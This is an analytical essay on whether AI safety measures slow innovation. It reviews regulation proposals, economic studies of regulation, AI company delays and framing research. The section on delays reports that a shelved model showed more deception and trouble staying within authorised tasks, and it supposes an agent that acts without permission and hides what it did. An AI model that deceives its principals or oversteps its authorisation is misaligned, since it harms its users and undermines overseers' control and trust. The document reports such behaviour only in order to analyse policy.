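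The email is cheap partly because its cost doesn't include the tests it reports. The leading labs already run such tests, so the extra burden on them would be small. A larger problem is that a report doesn't make an AI system safer until someone acts on it. If an official learns from the email that a model can help people build weapons, the next step might be to delay its release. Winter and Bullock's measures impose little burden because they leave the more burdensome decisions for later, which is sensible if those decisions may prove unnecessary. The two authors accept that stricter rules could become necessary if serious dangers appear.

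Daniel Castro supports safety work but opposes a slowdown in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, which the Center for Data Innovation published on September 16, 2026, the same day as Revell's Fox Business article. He wants governments and companies to test for dangerous capabilities, improve containment and monitoring, and study how to make AI follow human intentions. He also thinks progress can help, because more capable AI could recognise dangerous actions more reliably and give researchers better tools for finding faults. Slowing AI development could therefore deprive researchers of those tools.

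A model that finds security holes helps defenders only if they use it to fix the holes before attackers exploit them with a similar model. Castro's case against a slowdown also relies on his view that estimates such as a 10% chance of AI killing everyone have no empirical basis. He may be right that nobody can calculate the figure, but that doesn't mean the risk is small. His list shows that some safety work is compatible with rapid progress. Whether that work is enough depends on how much risk is left over, and he and the people calling for a slowdown disagree about that.

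The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also uses the phrase "false choice" about innovation and safety in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, but it favors different measures from Winter and Bullock. It would require developers of powerful models to disclose who built a model, when it was released, what time period its data covers, what it is for, which languages it supports and its terms of use, but not the results of safety tests. The firm does suggest that a government office test models for abilities that threaten national security. People who agree that safety and innovation are compatible can therefore still disagree about which rules a legislature should adopt.

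### Who benefits from each answer

Andreessen Horowitz makes money when the startups it invests in grow. It argues that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it needs trustworthy products rather than a brief boom. That is a fair point, but harm to people who are not customers of its startups may not reduce its returns. Its proposal to exempt less powerful models from disclosure would also suit small companies. Its *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* warns that a startup complying with a new state law would have to take engineers away from basic product work. This is plausible for a company with ten engineers, but the firm does not measure the burden, which would fall on businesses like those it invests in.

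Large technology companies have reasons both to oppose and to support regulation. They complain about compliance costs, and Bradford notes that Amazon commissioned a 2020 study that warned a proposed European competition law would reduce innovation. But a rule may strengthen a large company's position if the company can afford to comply and its smaller rivals can't. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* alleges that some of the advocacy groups behind AI regulation receive money from established corporations that benefit in this way, as well as from large philanthropic networks.

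Researchers and think tanks have stakes of their own. The Center for Data Innovation is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that technology companies help fund. Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on preparing to regulate AI, and some of that money would presumably go to specialists in their field. Bradford has written books about European regulation and wants her article to encourage the European Union to continue with it. These interests are a reason to give more weight to studies that measured the effects of rules, though they don't refute anyone's argument.

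### What economists have measured

The most studied digital rule is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018. Bradford cites an estimate that the 500 largest American companies had spent $7.8 billion complying with it by May of that year, or about $16 million each. Researchers also found that many apps left Google's app store after the law took effect, and concluded that it had substantially reduced innovation. Bradford objects that some of these apps were probably copies of others, so losing them wouldn't reduce innovation by much. The law also makes third-party data more expensive to collect, which is a particular problem for young AI companies because they often depend on it.

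*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026), a review of this research for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, cites a study covering 61 countries. In that study, firms heavily exposed to European markets lost an average of 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales after the GDPR took effect. Small technology firms did worse, while large providers of IT services had no significant decline. A company can earn less while inventing just as much, so these losses don't show that innovation slowed. But the difference between small and large firms matters for AI. A safety rule limited to the most expensive models would apply mainly to companies that can afford it, whereas the same rule applied to every developer could drive some startups out of the market.

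The most precise figures come from France, where several labour rules apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. These firms must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* to separate the effect of the rules from other differences between companies. If the rules discourage growth, firms with 45 to 49 employees should be unusually reluctant to develop something that would require them to hire.

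Aghion and colleagues found a sharp fall in the share of innovating firms just below the threshold. Firms of different sizes might differ for other reasons, so the researchers also looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Firms generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. The researchers used these patterns and an economic model to estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. They estimated that this lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%, which would leave the economy about 2% smaller after twenty years.

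This is strong evidence that regulation can reduce innovation, though it says little about AI safety in particular. Only the health and safety committee is obviously related to safety, and it protects a firm's own workers. The reduction in innovation also depends on obligations increasing suddenly when a firm reaches a fixed size. A similar threshold in an AI law might lead some developers to keep their models just below it, but companies far above it would not have that option. The model also treats the rules as a tax, so its estimate of the harm excludes any benefits to employees.

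Some writers have simplified the French result. The technology think tank ITIF (2021) described the labour rules as "higher taxes on firms with more than 50 employees" and reported that the tax stifled innovation. Aghion and colleagues compare the rules to a tax to measure their effect, but the rules are obligations, such as creating a works council. The distinction matters to readers who want to know what the firms or their workers got in return.

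The study also found that the harm was limited to patents for incremental improvements to existing technology. A brief from the libertarian Cato Institute gives the likely reason: a firm that innovates despite the threshold will try for something big, to avoid ending up only slightly above 50 employees. After the GDPR, a privacy law, took effect, by contrast, some firms moved from radical new products towards small improvements, according to Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen. These conflicting results make it unwise to predict from either case what kind of AI research a safety law would discourage.

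### Unclear rules

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen think the evidence on regulation in general is mixed, but the evidence against *uncertain* regulation is much stronger. A company that can't recover the money it puts into a new product has a good reason to wait until it knows what the rules will be. In the United States, the first medical device of a new kind spends about a third longer in approval than later devices of the same kind. Regulators may need some of the extra time to examine unfamiliar risks. But the delays shrink when regulators publish objective guidance, so at least part of the delay comes from companies not knowing what evidence they will have to provide.

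If the same is true of AI, considering only whether to have more or fewer rules overlooks one of the main causes of delay. A clear testing requirement might slow companies less than years of argument over whether there will be one. However, one of the studies Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite is only distantly related to AI. It is about uncertainty over monetary policy, which affects companies mainly through the cost and availability of finance.

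Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen's call for stable rules also conflicts with Winter and Bullock's call for flexible ones, with definitions that officials can update as the technology changes. Winter and Bullock's example is a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model that a fixed limit would have missed, because the final training run of its underlying model cost less than $6 million. But if officials can change the limit, a startup may not know whether it will be covered next year. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that flexibility involves tradeoffs, and this uncertainty could affect innovation even if no company ever paid a fine.

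### Rules that helped companies

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* collects evidence that oversight can speed innovation. The British financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision. Participating firms increased their funding by 15% and were 50% more likely to raise capital. The paper also reports that firms that completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. That comparison is weak because the firms that complete a regulator's tests were probably more promising to begin with. The sandbox also gives companies help and early access to the market, so it is poor evidence about rules that only add obligations.

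Environmental law is a closer parallel because it requires companies to reduce harm to other people. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a meta-analysis of 58 international studies, which found that environmental regulation consistently drives innovation. Much of that innovation may be in cleaner technology, though, and a company can invent a better filter while falling behind on its main product. The equivalent for AI would be a law that led to better safety tests but fewer new models. Whether that counts as more or less innovation depends on what people want from AI.

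The only figures about AI in this group come from IBM, which reported that common standards for recording where data comes from cut the time needed to clear data for use by 58% for outside data and 62% for its own. IBM sells software for governing AI and had chosen the standards itself, but the result is still a plausible real example of Plan C, in which better records make a company both faster and more careful.

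### Delays at AI companies

Three AI companies provide more direct evidence. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed it wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that researchers had found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

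OpenAI gave up a release date for safety, which was a real tradeoff but a fairly small one. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, less than two months after the earliest date the shelved model could have appeared. Some of what customers lost was also of doubtful value. A business that asks an AI agent to update a spreadsheet doesn't want the agent to do things without permission and then hide them, so a safety test for that behavior also tests whether the product works.

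Anthropic's delay came earlier in development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continues.

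Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher whose views Mills reported, leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Its *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities across the whole field by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The effect is smaller than the delay because rival companies can keep training their own models and Anthropic's smaller experiments go on.

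This is a forecast from a model, and it concerns dangerous capabilities, not useful products. If it is roughly right, an article claiming that Anthropic's caution is holding back AI would be wrong about the field, though Anthropic may still lose up to six weeks against its competitors. People who want a slowdown would also gain little from the delay itself, because slowing the world's progress by two or three days gives it only that much more time to prepare. Most of the benefit has to come from the work Anthropic does during the six weeks.

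In the third case, Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023 while they completed a mandatory security assessment. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the delay to show that Chinese companies face strict rules too, which weakens the argument that regulation at home will let China win the AI race. But the delay also weakens the article's own argument that oversight slows companies little, since six months is a long time in this industry. Later models mostly passed within weeks, once companies had standard documents to submit. The Chinese rules also require content reviews, so not all of the delay came from safety checks as Western labs understand them.

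In all three cases the delay is much easier to see than the benefit. A journalist can report that a model missed its October release, but nobody can identify the customer whose files it would have deleted. An accurate article about a delay can therefore make safety work look less worthwhile than it is.

### Which measures cost time

The evidence supports different answers for different measures.

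| Measure | Likely effect on speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model that fails its safety tests | Delay of weeks or months | OpenAI in 2026 |
| Postponing a large training run | Weeks for the company, perhaps days for the field | Anthropic's announcement and one forecast |
| Government approval before release | Months at first, possibly weeks once the process is routine | Chinese AI reviews, with a partial parallel in American medical devices |
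| Reporting existing test results, protecting whistleblowers | Probably negligible | Reasoning from what such rules require |
| Audits by outside experts | Probably some delay | No measurements |
| Automated testing, better data records | None at release, and sometimes a gain | IBM's figures and general reasoning |

Holding back a model does slow its developer, so a journalist who calls that a tradeoff is right. Critics of reporting rules haven't supplied evidence that those rules also slow developers, and claims about "safety" in general group together measures that affect the speed of development very differently. The effect also depends on the size of the company. A disclosure form that takes two employees a month is a nuisance to a company with thousands of staff, but it could stop all other work at a company with five.

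The most important gap concerns audits, because both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give outside evaluators access. Companies could quite easily measure the time audits take by recording how many hours their engineers spend with the evaluators and how many days they hold a finished model while the evaluators reach a decision. They should also record the faults that evaluators find early and estimate the repair time this saves.

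It is harder to measure how much each precaution reduces risk than how long it takes. In the invented example, every plan came with a known chance of an incident, so it was possible to calculate when a six-week delay was worth it. Real companies can count the weeks, but they can only roughly guess how much an audit or a postponed training run lowers the risk. A manager weighing the delay against the reduction in risk therefore has a fairly firm number for the first and a vague one for the second, and may give the firm number too much weight even before reading any news coverage.

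## How can wording change a judgement of risk?

The words an article uses for a delay or a risk can change a manager's decision even if the numbers stay the same. Psychologists have shown this most clearly with choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, where many people reverse their preference when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. AI news seldom presents such a clear choice. Journalists who present safety as a tradeoff mostly emphasize one true consideration over another. Experiments show that this emphasis can also change opinions about AI, but it is harder to tell whether the people who change their minds are making a mistake.

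### The disease problem

The classic demonstration of equivalence framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme.

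Another group of 155 read the same story, but with the outcomes described as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option. Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so both groups were choosing between the same two programmes. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

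A later example is closer to the tradeoffs that managers face. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* describes an experiment on treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and the period after it, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 patients who have radiation therapy, all survive the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Radiation is therefore safer at the start, but surgery gives a better chance of surviving five years.

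When the researchers gave these figures as numbers of survivors, 18% of people preferred radiation, compared with 44% when they gave them as numbers of deaths. Tversky and Kahneman think this is because cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero seems to people like a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. The wording changed how people weighed an early danger against a later benefit, and the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or business students with training in statistics.

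### Why people switch

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, called the reference point. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, so the difference between $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between $110 and $120. People also give more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion.

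Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the size of these effects. Their typical participant valued a gain of size x at x^0.88 and a loss of size x at −2.25 × x^0.88. With an exponent of 0.88, saving 600 people is worth only about 2.6 times as much as saving 200, whereas it would be worth three times as much if the exponent were 1. The table applies these formulas to the disease problem, multiplying the value of each uncertain outcome by its probability.

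| Option | Calculation | Value | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people saved for certain | 200^0.88 | 105.9 | 72% |
| One-in-three chance that 600 are saved | 1/3 × 600^0.88 | 92.8 | 28% |
| 400 people die for certain | −2.25 × 400^0.88 | −438.5 | 22% |
| Two-in-three chance that 600 die | 2/3 × −2.25 × 600^0.88 | −417.7 | 78% |

In the version about lives saved, saving 200 people for certain seems better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, because saving three times as many people feels less than three times as good. In the version about deaths, a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 certain deaths, because 50% more deaths feel less than 50% worse.

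The reversal comes from the exponent, and any exponent between 0 and 1 would produce it. Loss aversion, people's tendency to hate losses more than they like gains, does not cause the reversal. The 2.25 multiplies both options in the version about deaths, so the gamble would still have the higher value without it.

The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, because people tend to treat moderate and high ones as smaller than they are. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the one-in-three chance of a gain is almost unchanged, but the two-in-three chance of a loss counts as only about 0.56. In the version about deaths, the gamble's value then rises from −417.7 to about −353, which makes it more clearly the better choice.

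These values are only illustrative, because they were estimated from 25 graduate students choosing between sums of money. Taken literally, the formula also implies that everybody would choose the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other, but about a quarter of each group did the opposite. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, doubts that any single theory explains all the results, and cites a comparison in which a mixture of theories fitted most people best.

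Kühberger also reports that when Druckman worded the certain option as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", the wording no longer swayed people towards either programme. Nobody knows whether the extra word or the extra number was responsible. But the result suggests that some people in the original experiment were responding to an incomplete description, since "200 people will be saved" leaves the reader to work out what happens to the other 400.

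### When a delay counts as a loss

Loss aversion does matter when one option brings both a gain and a loss, as in a tradeoff. If each week of delay costs the imaginary company with the bill-paying AI assistant $300,000, testing for ten weeks instead of four would cost $1.8 million in delay and save an average of $3 million in incidents. The company should therefore choose the longer tests.

Suppose a journalist writes that longer testing would delay the product by six weeks. This makes the four-week schedule the reference point, from which longer testing brings a loss of $1.8 million and a gain of $3 million. If losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, the loss feels like $4.05 million, which outweighs the gain, so the manager rejects the longer tests. If the journalist instead writes that cutting tests would release the product six weeks early, the longer schedule becomes the reference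 point. The shorter schedule then brings a gain of $1.8 million and a loss of $3 million that feels like $6.75 million, so the manager keeps the longer tests.

Both sentences describe the same two plans, and the manager chooses whichever one the journalist treated as normal. Writing that safety "slows" innovation likewise treats development without safety work as normal, while writing that companies "speed up" by skipping safety work treats development with it as normal.

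This calculation follows from the theory, and it is easy to construct examples this way that seem right intuitively, so it needs testing on real articles about AI.

The manager may also read the article with a different reference point. Tversky and Kahneman thought that a person's frame depends partly on habits and norms. Someone whose schedule already includes ten weeks of testing won't see those weeks as a delay.

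A safety measure can also look better or worse depending on how a writer divides up the risk. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of an imaginary vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it more attractive when the researchers said it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains than when they said it worked in half of all cases. If half of an AI model's dangerous uses involved biological weapons, a filter that stopped all of those would probably impress readers more than one that halved dangerous uses in general, though the total reduction would be the same.

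### How large is the effect?

The disease problem has replicated well, though the effect is usually smaller than it was originally. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the share choosing the certain option differed by 50 percentage points between the two versions. In a meta-analysis of earlier studies reported by Kühberger, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a difference of 22 points. Another research team varied the numbers, the probabilities and the subject, using investments, animals and crops as well as human lives, and found an average difference of about 26 points. The effect also appeared in a survey with more than 100,000 participants in 49 countries.

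Other kinds of wording have weaker support. Psychologists often express an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. For the disease problem, d is about 0.60, roughly equivalent to 36% of people choosing an option under one wording and 64% under the other. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments, found a d of 0.50 between positive and negative descriptions of moral questions. This fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results.

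The effect is even smaller for messages that stress either the benefits of doing something or the harm of not doing it. Kühberger reports an effect of about 0.10 from earlier meta-analyses and considers the evidence weak. A company deciding whether to test its model will therefore probably respond similarly to "testing prevents accidents" and "skipping tests causes accidents". In research on food, positive wording had a strong effect on attitudes (0.82) but almost none on what people intended to do (0.05).

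### Stressing one side

The tradeoff frame works mostly by emphasis, so a reader whose view changes may simply be responding to new information.

Kühberger borrows Druckman's example of a speaker who can present government help for the poor as a humanitarian act or as public spending, both of which are accurate. Someone who hadn't thought about the spending and becomes less enthusiastic after hearing about it has not contradicted themselves.

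How much a reader should learn from a claim in an article depends on why the journalist included it. If a reporter interviews twenty startups and finds that most cancelled products because of a new rule, a story about lost innovation is good evidence against the rule. But if a newspaper adds an industry objection to every story about regulation, readers should learn very little from the objection, because it would have appeared whether or not the rule did any harm. People who mistake a routine objection for a finding will overestimate the harm, even if the article is accurate.

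This makes experiments on emphasis tricky to interpret. Researchers assign articles to participants at random, so the choice of article carries no information about AI. The participants usually have no reason to suspect this and may respond as they would to ordinary news. If an article changes their opinions, that doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

### Experiments on AI

By 2021, before ChatGPT's release, researchers had tested hopeful and alarming frames for AI, separately and together, and pictures of real AI assistants and frightening film robots. A more recent experiment measured support for regulation, which is more relevant to policy.

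Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested positive and negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising AI-enabled technology, while negative messages did the opposite. Positive messages also made people keener on AI-enabled appliances. The results were similar whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

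Favourable coverage of AI may weaken support for a rule mainly when it concerns the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Learning that AI saves energy removes one of the main reasons to regulate its environmental impact, but someone who learns that AI helps doctors may still want rules against fraud or dangerous models. If so, a story about rising profits would weaken support for safety rules less than a story about an AI model that passed its safety tests.

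Brodeur and colleagues did not test the tradeoff claim itself, since a message about AI's benefits need not suggest that safety would reduce them. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) came closer when it surveyed 1,202 American adults about AI regulation in July and August 2025. Majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities also favoured all five proposals for domestic regulation in the survey.

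Many of these people seem to have accepted that rules have drawbacks and decided that the rules were still worthwhile. The survey had no comparison group that never saw the argument, so support might have been even higher without it. But the survey does show that someone can accept the tradeoff frame and still choose safety. A researcher who finds that an article made readers believe in the tradeoff therefore can't assume that it also made them oppose regulation.

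The kind of risk in an article matters as well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that threats to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and that threats to humanity's existence had the least in every demographic group. Readers may therefore respond differently to an article that sets innovation against "AI safety" depending on whether they think of chatbots talking to children or of a superintelligence escaping control.

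Stories about existential risk do not distract people from AI's immediate harms, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025). Many people had assumed a tradeoff between the two. The finding concerns two kinds of risk, so it doesn't show whether news about innovation draws attention away from safety, but it is a reason not to assume so.

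### How praise for benefits can lower perceived risk

A favourable story may change a reader's view of the risks without mentioning them. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) studied why people tend to think a technology is less risky when they think it is more beneficial. In reality, riskier activities often bring greater benefits, because people tolerate danger mainly when they get a lot out of it. Alhakami and Slovic linked these judgements to people's overall feelings about a technology. Someone who likes it rates its benefits as high and its risks as low. Psychologists call this shortcut the affect heuristic, where "affect" means a feeling that something is good or bad.

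Finucane and colleagues (2000) tested whether people's feelings about a technology influence how they judge its risks and benefits. They gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power, varying only the description of the benefits or only that of the risks. People who read that the benefits were high tended to judge the risks as lower, despite learning nothing new about the risks. In another experiment, the link between judging benefits as high and risks as low grew stronger when people had to answer quickly, as we would expect if they were relying on a feeling instead of working through the details.

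A trade magazine might report that an AI system cuts a bank's loan approval time from five days to one, without mentioning wrongful refusals or leaked data. A manager impressed by the report may then think those problems are less likely, and may approve a smaller budget for testing.

It is sometimes reasonable to infer that a system is safer because it works well. A well-built system may be both faster and more reliable, and a customer who hears that it works well has learned something about its engineers. The inference fails when the same ability creates both the benefit and the danger. A model that is unusually good at finding security holes is more useful to people defending a network and more dangerous if an attacker uses it, so praise for its skill should make a reader more worried about misuse.

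The affect heuristic also conflicts with the tradeoff frame. If safety work really slows innovation, a company that innovates unusually fast may have skipped some of it, which is a reason to think its products are riskier. Someone relying on a good feeling about the company would instead think them less risky. An article that explicitly presents a tradeoff could even help such a reader by pointing out that the company may have gained speed by skipping safety work.

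Straightforward praise may therefore distort judgements of AI risk more than the tradeoff frame does. Business readers often see such praise, at least in the Danish trade press. But neither Alhakami and Slovic nor Finucane and colleagues studied AI, and a good general impression of AI may not influence a decision about policy.

### When people hear both sides

Most of these experiments gave each person one message, but people who follow AI policy meet several. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) studied how competing frames affect opinion. One issue they used was a proposal to limit a city's growth. Supporters could stress that it would preserve open space, and opponents that it would raise housing costs. This dispute is quite similar to one over whether AI rules are worth their economic cost.

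Each argument changed people's opinions when they read it alone. When people read two strong arguments on opposite sides, their opinions often ended up close to those of people who had read neither. Strong arguments still had more influence than weak ones when people read both, and an argument's quality mattered more than how often people heard it. A phrase such as "stifle innovation" may therefore have less influence than its frequency suggests if readers find it unconvincing.

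*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects on attitudes and emotions were small in more realistic experiments, where people saw competing frames. Most of this research is on ordinary citizens, so the effects on managers and politicians need to be tested separately.

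People can also supply the missing side themselves. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude that framing's effects are powerful but not inevitable, because anyone can reframe an issue. An executive who has had to withdraw a faulty product already knows that skipping tests can be expensive, while a founder who has never had an accident might not think of it.

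Competing frames move people back towards the opinion they would have held without either, which helps only if that opinion was reasonable. Someone who underestimated the risks of AI to begin with will still underestimate them after reading both "safety first" and "don't stifle innovation". Correcting that error requires information about how large the risk is, which neither frame provides.

Whether people encounter competing framings also depends on where they get their information. A legislator working on an AI bill will probably hear from companies, researchers and campaigners before voting. A Danish manager who relies on trade magazines gets much less variety, since those magazines seldom publish articles mainly about regulation. The manager may read an enthusiastic article about a new AI product and not see an opposing view for weeks.

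## What happens when people are told to choose between two goals?

Most people choose a protective goal over an economic one when they have to pick, though not in every period or country, and most answer "both" when that is an option. These experiments come closest to the tradeoff frame because they set the two goals against each other in one question, rather than presenting just one of them in a good or bad light. Most are about the environment or the Covid-19 pandemic, but a few recent surveys include a similar choice about AI.

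Setting two goals against each other can affect people's answers in two ways. It can leave out the option "both", as any forced choice does. It can also change how much weight people give each goal, for example by describing safety as something to protect and slower innovation as the sacrifice needed to protect it. Adding "both" to the answers fixes the first problem, but the wording may still sway people toward one goal.

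### Environment or economy

For decades, pollsters have asked people which of two statements is closer to their view. In a common version, one statement prioritizes the environment, "even if it causes slower economic growth and some loss of jobs". The other prioritizes growth and jobs, even if the environment suffers to some extent.

*Exploring the middle ground between environmental protection and economic growth* (Kaplowitz, Lupi and colleagues, 2013) added a middle answer to the usual choice between the two goals and found that most people did not think the goals excluded each other. Yeboah, one of the co-authors, had earlier described what appears to be the same experiment in *Communicating with Stakeholders and Accounting for Their Worldviews in Promoting Sustainability* (2009), which reports a survey of 3,922 students and employees of Michigan State University. A randomly chosen two-thirds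 saw only the usual two answers, and the rest could also pick "Both".

| Answer | With two answers | With "Both" added |
|---|---|---|
| Environment first | 73.5% | 30% |
| Both | Not offered | 62% |
| Economy first | 26.5% | 8% |

Nearly three-quarters of respondents put the environment ahead of jobs when those were the only two answers, but fewer than a third did when they could also answer "Both." Among those who still picked a single goal, about 79% picked the environment. An official who saw only the two-answer results would think opinion was more divided than it was, but would be right about which side was larger.

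The researchers ran the experiment because people who tested the survey beforehand repeatedly asked for a third answer. In the final survey, 2.3% of those offered two answers skipped the question, compared with 0.6% of those offered three. Yeboah also found that people who chose the environment when "Both" was available supported environmental measures more firmly than people who chose it from only two answers. The two-answer question had grouped committed environmentalists with people who only leaned that way.

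"Both" is an easy answer, though. People can pick it because they have concluded that clean industry creates jobs, or because they would rather not think about the conflict. It also doesn't help an official decide whether to let a factory pollute when it would otherwise close. *Mutually Reinforcing or Excluding*, a study of opinion on the environment and growth, argues for measuring how compatible people think the two goals are, as well as which one they would put first.

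Hand and Macheski (2003), in *Environment-Economy Trade-offs and Forest Environmentalism*, used a better set of answer choices. In 1996 they asked 844 residents of the US state of Georgia about managing forests and offered four options. Most respondents (72.1%) said both goals are important but the environment should come first. Another 13.3% said both are important but put the economy first. Only 8.5% gave the environment the highest priority even if it hurt the economy, and 5.3% did the reverse. Most people therefore valued both goals, and four in five leaned towards the environment.

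The question in Georgia began with a statement that forest management often involves "difficult trade-offs" between the environment and the economy. More than 85% still said that both were important. People can therefore be told about a tradeoff between two goals and still want both. Less than 1% answered "don't know", compared with as many as 42% in older national polls that offered only two substantive answers.

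### How firm is the choice?

People who choose environmental protection may change their minds when the price becomes clearer. Nadeau and colleagues (2022), in *Environment versus economy policy preferences*, asked people who had put the environment first whether they would still do so if it had direct economic costs, and substantially fewer did. Hand and Macheski cite a 2001 poll in which 75% of Americans were willing to pay $100 more a year for consumer goods to help reduce pollution, but only 61% were willing to pay $500 more.

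The state of the economy also affects which goal people choose. In 2009, during the recession, Gallup found for the first time that more Americans put economic growth ahead of the environment than the reverse. Growth still led by five points in March 2013, when the economy had substantially improved.

Canada has seen a similar reversal. Environics Institute's *Do Canadians Still Care About Climate Change* (2026) reports that 43% of Canadians agree that protecting the environment is more important than protecting jobs, while 48% disagree. In 2020, 52% agreed and 38% disagreed. The 48% are not all people who put jobs first, because anyone who thinks the two are equally important would also have to disagree. Even so, agreement fell by nine points while the cost of living became the problem that Canadians named most often.

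### Health or economy

In *The health-economy trade-off during the Covid-19 pandemic*, Carrieri, De Paola and Gioia (2021) tested how the wording of a tradeoff affects the weight people give to each side. They surveyed nearly 2,000 students at the University of Calabria in April 2020, while Italy was in lockdown. The survey asked students how they would weigh health and the economy if they were head of the government and had to plan the reopening. The five answers ran from caring "extremely" about health and "not much" about the economy to the reverse, with equal concern in the middle.

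The researchers randomly gave each student one of four wordings. The wordings described each goal either as something to protect or as something that would bring costs if it got worse.

| Health | Economy | Leaned to health | Equal concern | Leaned to economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Costs | 47.4% | 52.0% | 0.6% |
| Protection | Protection | 34.5% | 64.2% | 1.3% |
| Costs | Costs | 34.2% | 63.9% | 2.0% |
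| Costs | Protection | 30.0% | 68.3% | 1.7% |

Describing health as something to protect and the economy as a cost raised the share of students leaning towards health by 13 percentage points, compared with describing both as costs. The contrast between the two descriptions caused the increase, because the share was almost the same when both goals were things to protect as when both were costs. The wording had this effect even though students could choose equal concern, and most of those who moved came from that middle answer.

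The opposite wording, which presented the economy as the thing to protect, had much less effect. It lowered the share leaning towards health by four points, which could easily be chance with about 440 students in each group. Warnings that regulation will "stifle innovation" resemble this wording because they present innovation as the thing in danger. If the Italian result also held for AI, such warnings would move fewer people than a call to protect the public even if that somewhat limits innovation.

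There are good reasons to doubt that this finding would carry over fully to other audiences. The students were living through a deadly epidemic, and hardly any of them leaned towards the economy under any wording. An audience that cares more about growth might respond more strongly to wording that presents growth as the thing to protect. Only 17.5% of the students invited took part. Economics students gave more weight to the economy whatever the wording, so executives, many of whom have studied economics or business, may start from a different position than the average student.

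### New facts or new priorities?

People can change their minds about a tradeoff because they come to believe that protection sets back the other goal more or less than they had thought, or because they come to care more about one of the goals. Two large experiments on pandemic policy help to distinguish these reasons.

In *Lives or Livelihoods*, Settele and Shupe (2020) changed what people believed about the economic cost of shutdowns. In April 2020, they asked 8,861 Americans to imagine two similar cities during the 1918 flu pandemic. One shut down for a month and ended with 7% unemployment. Participants guessed the rate in the other city, which shut down for three months. Half then learned that research pointed to 6%, meaning the longer shutdown had come with less unemployment.

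Everyone then saw projected Covid-19 deaths for shutdowns of zero to six months and chose a length. People who had received the information expected less economic damage and preferred longer shutdowns. Settele and Shupe estimated that lowering someone's perceived economic cost by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely beliefs varied, added 13 days to the shutdown they preferred. Belief in a higher death toll added 11 days per standard deviation. The average preference was about four months, and Democrats wanted 24 days more than Republicans.

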